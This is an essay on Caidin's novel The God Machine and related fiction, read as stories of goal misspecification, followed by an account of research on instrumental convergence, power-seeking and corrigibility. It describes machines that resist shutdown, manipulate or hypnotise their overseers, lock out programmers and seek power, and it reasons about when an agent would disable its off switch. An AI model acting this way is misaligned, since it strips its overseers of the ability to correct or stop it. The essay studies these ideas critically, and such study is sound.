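# Martin Caidin's The God Machine (1968) and the danger of giving a machine the wrong goal

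## Caidin and the stories of computers in command before 1968

*The God Machine* is a 1968 thriller by the American aviation and space writer Martin Caidin, about a secret US government computer, Project 79, that begins to take control of the people who run it. In *$6 Million Man*, a post to a newsgroup on space history, the programmer Henry Spencer (1998) argued that Project 79 remains "a big fast moron" and becomes a menace by carrying out orders whose implications nobody had foreseen, rather than by waking up and rebelling, as the machine does in many novels with this plot.

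The mistake Spencer had in mind is now called goal misspecification, which means giving a machine an objective that differs from what its makers want, so that it does harm by pursuing that objective well. A machine that breaks down or does its job badly is a different problem. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an example from ordinary business in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, and the program works. The owner wants bottles he can sell, but nobody included that in the program. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsaleable stock may have bankrupted him.

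Caidin (1927–1997) knew machines well, mostly aircraft and spacecraft. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Caidin, Martin* entry credits him with more than 80 non-fiction books, most of them on aviation and space, and with founding the American Astronautical Society in 1953. He was a pilot and flew for several months with the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team. He used this background in his novels. *Marooned* (1964), about the rescue of an astronaut stuck in orbit, drew on Project Mercury, NASA's first programme of crewed flights. *Cyborg* (1972) became the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*. Spencer, however, thought the computer technology in *The God Machine* "ludicrous" and kept the book for its account of why the machine does what it does.

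### Ruling computers in Asimov, Dick and Jones

The premise was old by 1968. Samuel Butler had written about machines evolving until they replace people in *Erewhon* (1872), and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry notes that the artificial brains of the early pulp magazines tended to go mad and turn on their makers. Real computers of the 1940s and 1950s were enormous, and H. Bruce Franklin observed in *Computers in Fiction* (2000) that after the Second World War writers began to imagine one colossal machine doing the calculating for a whole society. Isaac Asimov, Philip K. Dick and D. F. Jones each found a different reason for things to go wrong when a machine is given that much work.

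Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in his collection *I, Robot*, takes place in 2052. Four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, run the world economy and, in the summary by Deseret News (2026), have done away with shortages, famine and unemployment. They count as robots, so they are bound by Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Then small errors appear. There is too much steel, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a Spanish mercury mine produces less than it should. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking instructions from a Machine. He thinks they are ignoring the Machines' answers in order to discredit the system.

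The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes instead that the Machines make the errors deliberately, to protect themselves. She reasons that because they serve no single person, the First Law becomes for them a rule against harm to humanity. In her view, economic dislocation harms humanity most, and its most likely future cause is the destruction of the Machines. She says: "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us." The errors are very slight, just large enough to ease the Machines' enemies out of positions where they could do damage. One member of the Society loses his iodine plant and takes a lesser job in a rival one. Disobeying a Machine is useless too, because it learns how far a given executive tends to stray from its answers and adjusts the next one so that the executive's altered version comes out right.

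Everything here follows from the task. The Machines have no ambition, and people lose control of their future because a calculating system has followed an approved rule further than its makers had thought it through. Whether to call this harm is another matter. Byerley finds the idea horrible and Calvin thinks it may be wonderful; Asimov himself, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, was consistently favourable to a society run by machines. His optimism rests on a large assumption, though. Calvin allows that the Machines might steer humanity towards a pastoral life, or a caste system, without telling anyone, and she trusts that if they do, it will be for the best. She never considers that the Machines' working definition of human good might be wrong. (She also admits that her whole theory is a guess, and nothing in the story tests it.)

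Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) begins with a similar handover. An atomic war ends in 1992, and the following year the surviving nations agree to the Lisbon Laws. According to The World Dick Made's *Vulcan's Hammer* page, these laws give supercomputers absolute power because computers are considered objective and impartial. The computers must set policy for the whole planet so that there is never another war. A world government called Unity carries out their decisions, and only its managing director may communicate with the newest machine, Vulcan 3. Vulcan 3 destroys its predecessor, Vulcan 2, and builds mobile devices, the hammers of the title, which first gather information and later hunt down opponents. In the end, one of Unity's regional directors leads a raid on Vulcan 3's underground fortress and destroys the machine.

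Dick blames the machine's own will. Before its destruction, Vulcan 2 reports that its successor is "in essence alive" and predicts that it will show something like an organism's survival drive. Dick's characters conclude that the successor is a new living thing that regards people as objects, and its original orders hardly matter in their explanation. The book also supports an explanation based on those orders. In that version, a machine responsible for keeping order infers that a movement called the Healers is growing and means to abolish it, so it treats the movement as a threat to the order it has to keep.

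Jones's *Colossus* came out in Britain in 1966 and in the United States in January 1967. Its computer defends the United States of North America from a site inside the Rocky Mountains, with sole control of the nuclear missiles. Its makers have built it so that nobody can turn it off and, in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1967), "no human being can touch Colossus". The government thinks an unemotional machine that nobody can interfere with should be safer than a president.

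Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and requests a direct link. Colossus's creator, Charles Forbin, is surprised by the initiative but agrees because the request seems to fit the defence mission. The two computers exchange information faster than either side can follow, and the alarmed governments cut the connection. Colossus then fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither computer will intercept the missiles until the link is restored. The leaders give in, but thousands of people still die. Later, when technicians tamper with the warheads, Colossus fires a missile at Los Angeles as punishment. By the end, it has announced that it governs the world and assures Forbin that he will come to respect and even love it.

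A fair amount of the computer's early behaviour comes from its task. A defence computer has good reason to find out about a rival system, to keep a source of information open and to deter sabotage of its weapons. Its plans to improve mankind are harder to explain by an order to defend one country, and Kirkus Reviews took the machines to be "capable of free thought". Jones mixes the two causes and doesn't seem much interested in separating them. On either reading, the trouble is irreversible because the human designers made sure that nobody could correct the machine.

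Franklin counts *Colossus* among a group of 1960s stories about computers that destroy or subjugate people. HAL, the spaceship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), comes closer to a case where the fault lies in the orders. Franklin describes HAL as "driven psychotic" by the conflict between its logical nature and a programmed lie. The bad instruction does its harm by making HAL malfunction, whereas on Spencer's reading of Caidin's novel, published the same year, Project 79 never malfunctions.

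### Wiener and the monkey's paw

The clearest statement before 1968 of what can go wrong when a machine works perfectly was a non-fiction article that Norbert Wiener published in *Science* in 1960. Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The article grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. He began by rejecting the comfortable belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, which he thought a checkers-playing program had already refuted.

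Arthur Samuel of IBM had written that program. Wiener described how this kind of machine works in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). It scores every legal move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, each multiplied by a weight, and plays the move with the highest score. Between games it reviews its record and changes the weights, say from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2, to favour the kinds of position that turned up in games it won. After ten to twenty hours of play, such a machine could beat the man who had programmed it, with tactics he had not foreseen. The weights change constantly, but the definition of winning stays fixed, because it comes from the rules of checkers, which nobody disputes.

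War has no such rules. Wiener thought it likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, but he saw that nobody could train one on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably have already wiped out humanity. The machine would have to learn from a war game, and somebody would have to decide how to score it. If the scoring differed from what the country actually wanted, Wiener wrote, the machine might well produce a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed the nation's survival. In the book he wrote more bluntly that the machine will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory.

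Both texts illustrate the point with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major shows a family a dried paw that grants three wishes. The father takes it and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where the son works tells the parents that their son has died in an accident there and that the company is offering them £200. They wish for him back, but when something knocks at the door, they use the third wish to send it away. Wiener commented that magic is literal-minded and "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The father never said that he didn't want the money if it meant his son's death. Such a condition is easy to leave out of a program because nobody would think to say it. Wiener then connected his two examples, remarking that people who program a war game for a nuclear campaign will ask for the £200 and forget to mention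 the son.

Ordinary wishes seldom turn out this way because people can watch what is happening and change course. Wiener argued that a machine might take that chance away, either because it acts before its operators have enough information to know they should stop it, or because its makers built it so that nobody can inspect its progress until it has finished. In either case, he argued, the purpose had better be the one people really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He did not think that failsafe devices would make up for a wrong purpose. An engineer can design a pump to fail by emptying itself instead of exploding, but only because the engineer already knows that pumps explode. Such devices are of very little use against a danger that nobody has recognised.

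This was an argument from analogy, and Samuel's program supports only part of it. The program showed that a machine could outplay its maker by unforeseen means, but its goal was fine, so it did not show a badly chosen goal leading a machine to do harm. Wiener also worried about more than machines taking instructions literally. In the same article he compared the machine to a clever slave, whose owner wants complete intelligence and complete obedience and cannot have both, and he thought that Butler's old fear of machines dominating people was coming nearer. The war game and the monkey's paw, however, require only a capable machine and an incomplete instruction, not rebellion, which is very close to what Spencer found in Caidin.

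### Whether Caidin had read Wiener or Jones

Caidin could have read Wiener and *Colossus* before writing *The God Machine*, but there is no known evidence that he did. Wiener's article came out eight years before the novel and his book four, and American readers could buy *Colossus* about fourteen months before Caidin's novel appeared in March 1968. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction names neither writer as an influence on him. In *Two by Martin Caidin*, David Vineyard (2016) compares the novel with *Colossus* and finds it perhaps less thoughtful, but doesn't suggest that Caidin knew the earlier book. He also remarks that Caidin was never really part of the science fiction community, which makes it a little less safe to assume that he kept up with its novels. The first reviews don't provide evidence either. Kirkus Reviews (1968) compared the novel to Frankenstein. It also called the computer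 "cybernetic", but by then the word had spread too far beyond Wiener's own readers to show a link to him. Caidin's papers are in the American Heritage Center at the University of Wyoming, where a letter or a note on the manuscript might still settle the question.

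## What Project 79 was told to do and what it did

Reviewers and readers of *The God Machine* describe the orders behind Project 79's actions, but none quotes them. They mostly agree on the events but disagree about what the machine was for and whether it ever becomes conscious. Whether Caidin wrote a story about goal misspecification or a more ordinary one about a computer that rebels depends on those two points.

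### Steve Rand against the machine

The narrator, Steve Rand, is a cybernetics specialist who helps create the computer. According to the blurb on PaperBackSwap's *The God Machine* page, a scheme called Project Pied Piper has been luring the best young minds into government service, and Rand is its latest and perhaps most brilliant recruit. He develops a very powerful artificial intelligence for the military, then begins to doubt that he can control it. The blurb belongs to Baen Books' June 1989 paperback, which Author Wars' *The God Machine* page lists with its 1968 copyright. The name of the recruiting scheme probably comes from the novel, but the blurb is plainly 1980s advertising, and its tone, as in calling Rand "the hottest hacker of them all", is probably not Caidin's. Kirkus Reviews, writing when the book was new, described Rand's job more narrowly, as programming the machine after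 the project picks him to do so.

Caidin tells these events out of order. Vineyard reports that when the book opens, Rand has just survived an attempt on his life, and that he soon becomes convinced the computer was behind it. The accounts don't explain how the computer arranged the attempt. Presumably it used people, because Rand also comes to believe that it has taken control of his colleagues. An August 2013 reader review on Goodreads' *The God Machine* page says that Rand suspects it of controlling the rest of the staff through hypnosis. Rand finds only a couple of allies inside the project. Vineyard mentions a fellow scientist, and plot summaries describe the two as a mathematician and a security agent.

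The science fiction writer and editor Lester del Rey reviewed the paperback in the magazine *If* in November 1969. He wrote that the computer and the man spend the story trying to kill each other, and that Caidin knew enough about both to make it a good fight. By now Rand suspects that the machine is leading the world to nuclear catastrophe as well as taking over its keepers. To destroy it, he has to overcome its near-total knowledge of what goes on around it and get past a radioactive core that can kill him.

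### Why nobody can pull the plug

Caidin's plot depends on people not always being able to unplug a computer. In 1962 a local newspaper had reassured readers who worried about machines taking over the world that "one can always pull out the plug". *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962) quoted the line in a survey of computer stories for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*.

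Part of the reason is the machine's design. In del Rey's account, the designers have put everything they know into it and made it almost invulnerable and "totally autocratic" to protect it from human tampering. This is a reasonable precaution in a military project, since an enemy agent who reached the controls could do enormous damage. But the same barrier also stops a programmer who has found a mistake, unless somebody plans in advance how to tell the two apart. The designers of Jones's Colossus made the same choice. Vineyard doesn't say whether the radioactive core is another deliberate defence or just part of the machinery, though the effect on Rand is the same.

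The computer is also hard to shut down because it takes over the people who would ordinarily do so. Del Rey says it is taking over the men who should be controlling it, and Kirkus Reviews says it takes over its programmers too. This would also explain why Rand has so few people to turn to. If the hypnosis works, the project can go on looking normal from outside, with every post filled and nobody in a position to object.

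One reader on Goodreads describes a slower kind of control, in which a learning computer in a military project goes unchecked while it makes decisions that affect political policy. Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, had explained how this could happen with the computers of her own day. In her view, whoever writes the program settles which questions to ask and which information counts, so the final decision is merely the last obvious step, even though people like to say that the machine only gathers and analyses information and a human being decides. A government that relied on Project 79 in this way would give up some control even before anyone on the staff was hypnotised.

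Kirkus Reviews adds that the machine can do everything except lie or fabricate. A ban on false statements doesn't rule out hypnosis or killing, so a computer could obey it and still take over the building. That would be a smaller case of the mistake Spencer found in the whole novel, where an instruction covers the danger people foresaw and misses the others. The detail is weak evidence, though, because the reviewer mentions it mainly to set up a joke about the book's duller stretches and doesn't explain whether the designers imposed the limit or the machine just lacks the ability.

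### The missing order

Spencer comes closest to describing the order. He refers to more than one task and calls them "seemingly straightforward and quite plausible", but he doesn't say what they were.

It is easy to assume that somebody told Project 79 to prevent war. Dick's Vulcan 3 has that job, and the idea runs through later films too. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), a paper that sorts real and fictional failures by type, describes the computer in the film of *Colossus* as imprisoning humanity to end conflict. It finds the same goal in VIKI, the controlling computer of the film *I, Robot*, and in the robots of Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947). Caidin himself used a related idea a year after *The God Machine*. In his novel *The Mendelov Conspiracy* (1969), as the *Nuclear Holocausts Bibliography* summarises it, conspirators build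 fake flying saucers that set off nuclear bombs and power plants around the world, in order to frighten governments into disarming. Millions of people die before the United States and Russia agree. Those conspirators are human, though, and no reviewer or reader attributes a similar aim to Project 79. Del Rey's account even points the other way, since a machine that is taking the world towards nuclear catastrophe would be making a very poor job of preventing war. (It could still have had that order and reasoned its way somewhere terrible, but then one would expect a reviewer to mention such a striking irony.)

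The accounts also differ on what the computer was for. Spencer says that its makers built it solely as a research project. Del Rey calls it the master computer for the whole American war effort, and the 1989 blurb also describes the military as the customer. These accounts can be partly reconciled. Del Rey writes that the machine "will handle" the war effort, so the novel may take place while it is still an experiment and the armed forces are waiting for it. Spencer may also have meant only that nobody had yet given it weapons to command. But the difference affects how surprising the disaster is. A computer that runs a nuclear arsenal is dangerous from the first day, and a bad order is only one of many things that could go wrong. A research machine has to work out how to gain world power from a laboratory, which was the part of the book Spencer admired.

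Caidin had some professional knowledge of the military side. According to a note in his thriller *Almost Midnight* (1971), quoted in the bibliography, he worked for the state of New York from 1950 to 1954 as a nuclear warfare specialist, analysing what nuclear and other weapons would do to American targets. Nuclear war may still be less central to *The God Machine* than del Rey's summary suggests. In *Nuclear Holocausts*, Brians's checklist of stories in which the world narrowly escapes nuclear war includes Caidin's *Operation Nuke* but not this novel. He warns that the checklist is incomplete, so the omission is only weak evidence.

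The hardest gap to fill is the reasoning that leads the machine from its tasks to influencing the staff. Spencer thought Caidin had explained this very well, but Spencer wrote only two paragraphs and didn't repeat the explanation. Going by his description, the logic must be roughly that the staff can change the machine's tasks or stop its work, so their decisions affect whether the tasks get done. If nothing in the orders forbids influencing people's minds, influencing the staff is another way of getting a result, and an experienced programmer who has become suspicious is an obstacle. Later theorists called the general form of this argument instrumental convergence. Caidin may have supplied quite different steps.

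### Whether Project 79 wakes up

Most short descriptions of the novel treat the machine as a conscious rebel, and plot summaries commonly say that it gains sentience. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the machine beside Colossus among huge computers with "delusions of grandeur and the power to back them up". An admiring Goodreads review from September 2024 calls it a sentient entity with its own motivations and desires. Vineyard says more cautiously that it "may have achieved true AI".

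Spencer flatly denies this. He also denies that the machine liberally reinterprets its purpose, as Asimov's Machines do with the First Law. He says it just follows orders. The Goodreads reader of August 2013 independently gives a similar description of Project 79, as a supercomputer "which takes its programming directives to their logical limit".

In her survey, Ascher put stories in which machines become conscious and turn on their makers under one heading. An example is Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), where a metal brain starts building giants three hundred feet high to conquer the world. She put stories about careless instructions under another heading, "Literal Fulfilment". In "They've Been Working On …", somebody leaves a seemingly minor detail out of the program that routes and schedules a railroad, and confusion follows. In "Dumb Waiter", a computer that runs a city's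 routine services gets in the way when the inhabitants try to come home after a war. The literal-minded computers in her examples cause muddles but don't seek to dominate, as the conscious machines do. On Spencer's reading, Project 79 does try to take over the world, but for the same kind of reason that the railroad computer disrupts the trains, a flaw in its instructions.

Spencer is probably right, though two readers' reports are not enough to settle the question. He was making a specific point about the machine's motive, and he had kept the book. The people who call the machine conscious mostly do so in passing. The encyclopedia covers six novels in one sentence, and the enthusiastic 2024 review names no characters and describes no events. So many novels of this type contain an awakening that someone who only vaguely remembered the plot would be more likely to add one than to leave one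 out. Del Rey, who wrote only a year and a half after publication, never mentions consciousness.

Rand's first-person narration may have caused some of the confusion. He is a frightened man whom the computer has apparently tried to kill, so he would naturally describe it as an enemy with a will. A reader could easily mistake his view for the novel's explanation. The 2013 reviewer carefully describes the hypnosis as something Rand suspects.

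Whether the novel is a story of goal misspecification depends on where Project 79's aim comes from. Consciousness doesn't settle this, because a conscious machine could follow a bad order faithfully and an unconscious one could go wrong because of a broken circuit. If everything Project 79 does serves the tasks its makers gave it, and they would be horrified to see those tasks carried out this way, the novel is about goal misspecification. If at some point the machine acquires a wish to rule that the tasks don't explain, the novel is closer to *Vulcan's Hammer*. Del Rey's version fits either reading, since a war computer that steers towards nuclear catastrophe might be pursuing a bad definition of victory, as in Wiener's war game, or might have plans of its own.

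According to Kirkus Reviews, the machine is ready to take over its own programming, which is the hardest detail to reconcile with Spencer's account. If that means writing itself new goals, the machine is no longer mindlessly following orders. But it could equally mean locking the programmers out so that nobody can change the goals it already has, in which case the takeover would be another consequence of the original orders. The review is too brief to show which. It quotes a line of what seems to be the computer's output, beginning "INSPECTION RANDOM PATTERN CHECK MECHANICAL", which reads more like a maintenance schedule than the speech of a newly conscious mind, although many conscious computers in fiction talk like that.

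The 2013 reviewer complains that the book is rather illogical for a story about logic, because the machine goes to extremes where a subtler approach would have worked better. The attempt on Rand's life, for example, fails and leaves the man who knows the computer best looking for a way to destroy it. Asimov's Machines handle their opponents far more cleverly. A machine that blunders like this is also a weaker illustration of goal misspecification, in which the harm comes from doing the job *well*. Spencer's phrase "big fast moron" is a partial defence, because the machine has speed rather than judgement and no reason to prefer gentle methods unless somebody told it to. That explains the violence better than it explains the bad tactics, which probably have more to do with Caidin's need to write a thriller.

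### Padding, contrivance and bad computers

The first reviewers were lukewarm. Kirkus Reviews found parts of the book "leaden" and could only imagine an audience somewhere between *Argosy*, a men's adventure magazine, and *Scientific American*. Del Rey was kinder, perhaps partly because he had met Caidin several times on an all-night radio programme and remembered him as a keen young science fiction fan. He recommended the novel, finding it smoother than *Marooned*, with better characters. He thought Caidin mainly wanted to warn people about growing military power, but that the warning got lost in the final fight, which depends on a device he called ingenious but contrived. He hoped for a sequel that would treat the theme more completely, but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists none.

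Later readers have tended to enjoy the story and forgive the science. Vineyard reread it and still admired its pace, comparing Rand's narration to Mickey Spillane's hard-boiled detective novels, including the violence and the fairly explicit sex scenes. The reader of August 2013 was less patient and thought padding got in the way of the more interesting conflict between Rand and the computer. There is little dispute about the technology. Dwayne Day had called Caidin a great underrated hack and estimated that about two thirds of the technical material in his books was right. Spencer's post was a reply to Day, and he thought the estimate too generous. Spencer could scorn the computing in *The God Machine* and still praise the motive, because an argument about orders and their consequences doesn't depend on how the circuits work.

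### A precursor, with no known influence

No AI researcher is known to have cited *The God Machine*, and histories of the idea that machines might endanger humanity usually name other people. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of risks that AI poses to whole societies, includes a short history that begins with fiction by Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek and moves on to warnings from the scientists Alan Turing, Wiener and I. J. Good. It credits Wiener with seeing how hard it is to put the right purpose into a machine, and says Good worried about machines that rapidly improve themselves. It does not mention Caidin. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* discusses *Colossus*, the *Terminator* series and the film *Her* as fictional failures, but nothing by Caidin.

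Science fiction scholars have also paid the book little attention. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction includes it in one list in the article on computers, and the article on Caidin mentions the title without discussing it, although it covers *Cyborg* in some detail. *The God Machine* includes some discussion of bionics, the replacement of body parts with machinery, which Caidin made the subject of *Cyborg* four years later. People remember him for the *Cyborg* books and their television versions. Only 80 people have rated *The God Machine* on Goodreads. One of them, who had loved it since finding it in her high school library, wrote in 2011 that it "rather vanished without a trace".

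## Later theories of why a machine would seek power and resist being switched off

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. The paper is the transcript of a talk he gave in Memphis in March 2008, forty years after *The God Machine* appeared. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, all without being told to. He defined an intelligent system as anything that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. The robot can't win games while it is off, so letting someone turn it off would work against its goal.

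*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, uses the same robot to answer a reassurance that roboticists often give nervous visitors, "We can always unplug it!" The local newspaper had told its readers the same thing, almost word for word, in 1962.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, defines them as tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), accepted the idea but disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. This matters for the dispute over whether Project 79 wakes up. If a machine can have a reason to protect itself without fearing death, its attempt to do so is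 no evidence that it has become conscious.

Bostrom called the idea instrumental convergence. He argued that some things would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction and planning. Spencer's "big fast moron" could be quite intelligent by that definition, failing only to understand what its makers had meant.

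### Survival, fixed goals and resources

The argument that a machine would protect itself is the simplest. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then, so Bostrom expected even agents that place no value on their own survival to protect themselves as a means to their goals. Project 79 fits this argument in that it apparently tries to kill the programmer who wants to destroy it. Its near-invulnerability is poor evidence, though, because its designers built it that way.

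An agent also has reason to keep its goal unchanged. Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. That future is a disaster by the agent's current goal, so it should guard against the change. Bostrom thought keeping the same goal was even more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself, because a copy with the same goal will carry on the work. But he allowed exceptions in which an agent might, for example, alter its goals so that others will trust it in a bargain, or drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store.

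Kirkus Reviews mentioned, without explaining, that Project 79 is ready to take over its own programming. The theory favours reading this as the machine locking its programmers out, because a machine devoted to its orders would have little reason to write itself new ones and a strong reason to stop anyone else from doing so. Caidin may not have thought of it that way.

Omohundro and Bostrom both put resources last on their lists. Omohundro named space, time, matter and free energy, which help with almost any goal. Bostrom argued that even a machine told to make just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources indefinitely, if it gave up nothing to get them, to keep checking that it had made 32. He added that an agent without easy ways of getting or using resources may find the effort not worthwhile. Project 79, a laboratory computer in 1968, is in roughly that position. It has no factories,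 and the most useful things within its reach are the people who work there, whom it takes over. No reviewer describes it seizing more hardware or copying itself elsewhere, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

### One outcome against three

Several researchers have stated versions of these arguments mathematically, often building on a theorem that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their proof uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function scores the states, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that yield the most reward. The team asked how many of the possible reward functions would make a given action the best.

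Suppose a machine can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes gets a random score, drawn independently from the same distribution with no ties, each is equally likely to score highest. Switching off is therefore best in one case out of four and staying on is best in the other three, even though nothing in the scoring rewards survival. If staying on offered 999 outcomes, switching off would be best in only one case out of a thousand.

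The result doesn't depend on chance. The fixed scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 different orders, and the switched-off outcome gets the 4 in six of them. Turner and colleagues proved their theorem by reshuffling scores like this. Roughly, if the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, then for any reward function at least as many reshuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. They illustrated the theorem with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but discarding the usual points. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most ways of scoring the game make it best to escape.

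They defined power as how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. If the scores in the small example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the machine that is off has an expected score of 0.5, and the machine that can pick the best of three outcomes has an expected score of 0.75. But an action that gives more power isn't always the best one. In one of their examples, going north keeps three outcomes within reach and going north-east keeps two, so north gives more power. North-east is still best for two thirds of random scorings, because it reaches its two outcomes more directly.

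The theorem makes the strong assumptions that there are finitely many states, that the machine can observe which one it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. The result about switching off also assumes that the machine maximizes only its average reward over an endless future, so it doesn't matter if the route to a good outcome is slow or gives low reward along the way. "Most reward functions" means most of the reshufflings, each counted once, but real designers try to pick a good function and may well pick one of the exceptions.

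Turner and colleagues warned that the policies systems learn through training are rarely optimal, and that they had not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power, though they expected their main conclusions to carry over. They illustrated the problem with assuming perfect play by noting that there is a policy on which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Project 79 is also some way from optimal, since it bungles a murder.

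### Useful things that nobody pursues

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found in *Instrumental Divergence* that an ideally rational agent with randomly picked desires, facing a single choice between two acts, is equally likely to prefer either one. The four outcomes show how this is consistent with the theorem. Suppose the machine that stays on can't choose among its three outcomes and instead gets one at random, with equal odds. Staying on is then worth the average of three random scores. If high and low scores are equally likely, that average is as likely to fall below the switched-off score as above it, so the chance that the machine prefers staying on drops from three in four to one in two. Staying on had been an advantage only because the machine could choose later.

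Gallow found biases towards acts that allow more choices later, towards keeping one's desires, and towards leaving less to chance. He found no bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. A novel and disruptive machine might even leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting down. He concluded that these findings give, at best, weak support to the fear of a catastrophe.

He also argued that a goal can be useful without being likely to be pursued. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Hoarding resources first would only delay a machine told to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible.

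Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, took the same point further. He noted that money would serve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argued that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that machines will pursue power even if it means permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad agreed that goals could go badly wrong if programmers had to write them as simple instructions, but he doubted that advanced systems would need to be given goals that way. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

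A polite answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act over a long task with real tools. Thorstad's distinction is still useful for the novel, because Project 79 is the kind of machine he set aside. On Spencer's reading, it has nothing to weigh against its orders. If Thorstad is right, Caidin's logic is sound for such a machine but applies less to systems that learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

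*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) separately challenges the idea that a rational agent would keep its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal violates no rule of means-end reasoning, because once the goal is gone, the agent has no goal that it is failing to pursue. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it offers limited reassurance. A machine that uses its present scores to compare possible futures, as Omohundro's robot does, will still give a low score to a future in which it has a different goal, and will act to avoid that future.

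In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) found "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He thought the claim might be of little use for prediction, however, because one often can't say which option carries more power without knowing the agent's goals. He considered it more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Project 79 would come closer to that description once it controls its staff than as a laboratory experiment, so the theory is probably a better guide to the later stages of its takeover than to the first step.

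### Machines that accept correction

Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for someone to counteract it. In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues hoped to do so by building in a property they called corrigibility. A corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have reasons by default to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this definition and compares an incorrigible machine to an employee who can block every attempt at dismissal through legal technicalities or by manipulating people. In Caidin's novel, Project 79 also manipulates people.

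Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, listed four conditions from Soares's paper. The system should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, but no incentive to prevent people from pressing it or to press it itself. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. The third condition rules out the obvious fix, a large reward for shutting down, because a machine with that reward shuts itself down instead of working. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes other approaches. Designers can adjust the rewards so that the machine is indifferent to shutdown, have it act as if shutdown will never happen, or make it uncertain about its own goal.

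*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) developed the last of these. Its robot tries to do whatever is worth most to a person, without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the person knows which.

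| Robot's choice | Action worth +10 (probability 0.7) | Action worth −20 (probability 0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the person lets the good action through and stops the bad one. The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving its off switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to obey. If the person makes the wrong call with probability *e* in both cases, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is still better than acting at once if they are wrong less than about 46% of the time. Some overseers would be wrong more often than that, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

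A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to wait for a human overseer's approval. If it is sure that an action is worth +10, waiting for a flawless overseer also yields 10. If it thinks the overseer might stop it by mistake one time in a hundred, waiting is worth only 9.9, so it would disable its off switch, even if the action's true value were −20. Project 79 is in this position if it treats its orders as a complete statement of what its makers want. It would then learn nothing about those orders from Steve Rand's alarm, only that he might interfere with them.

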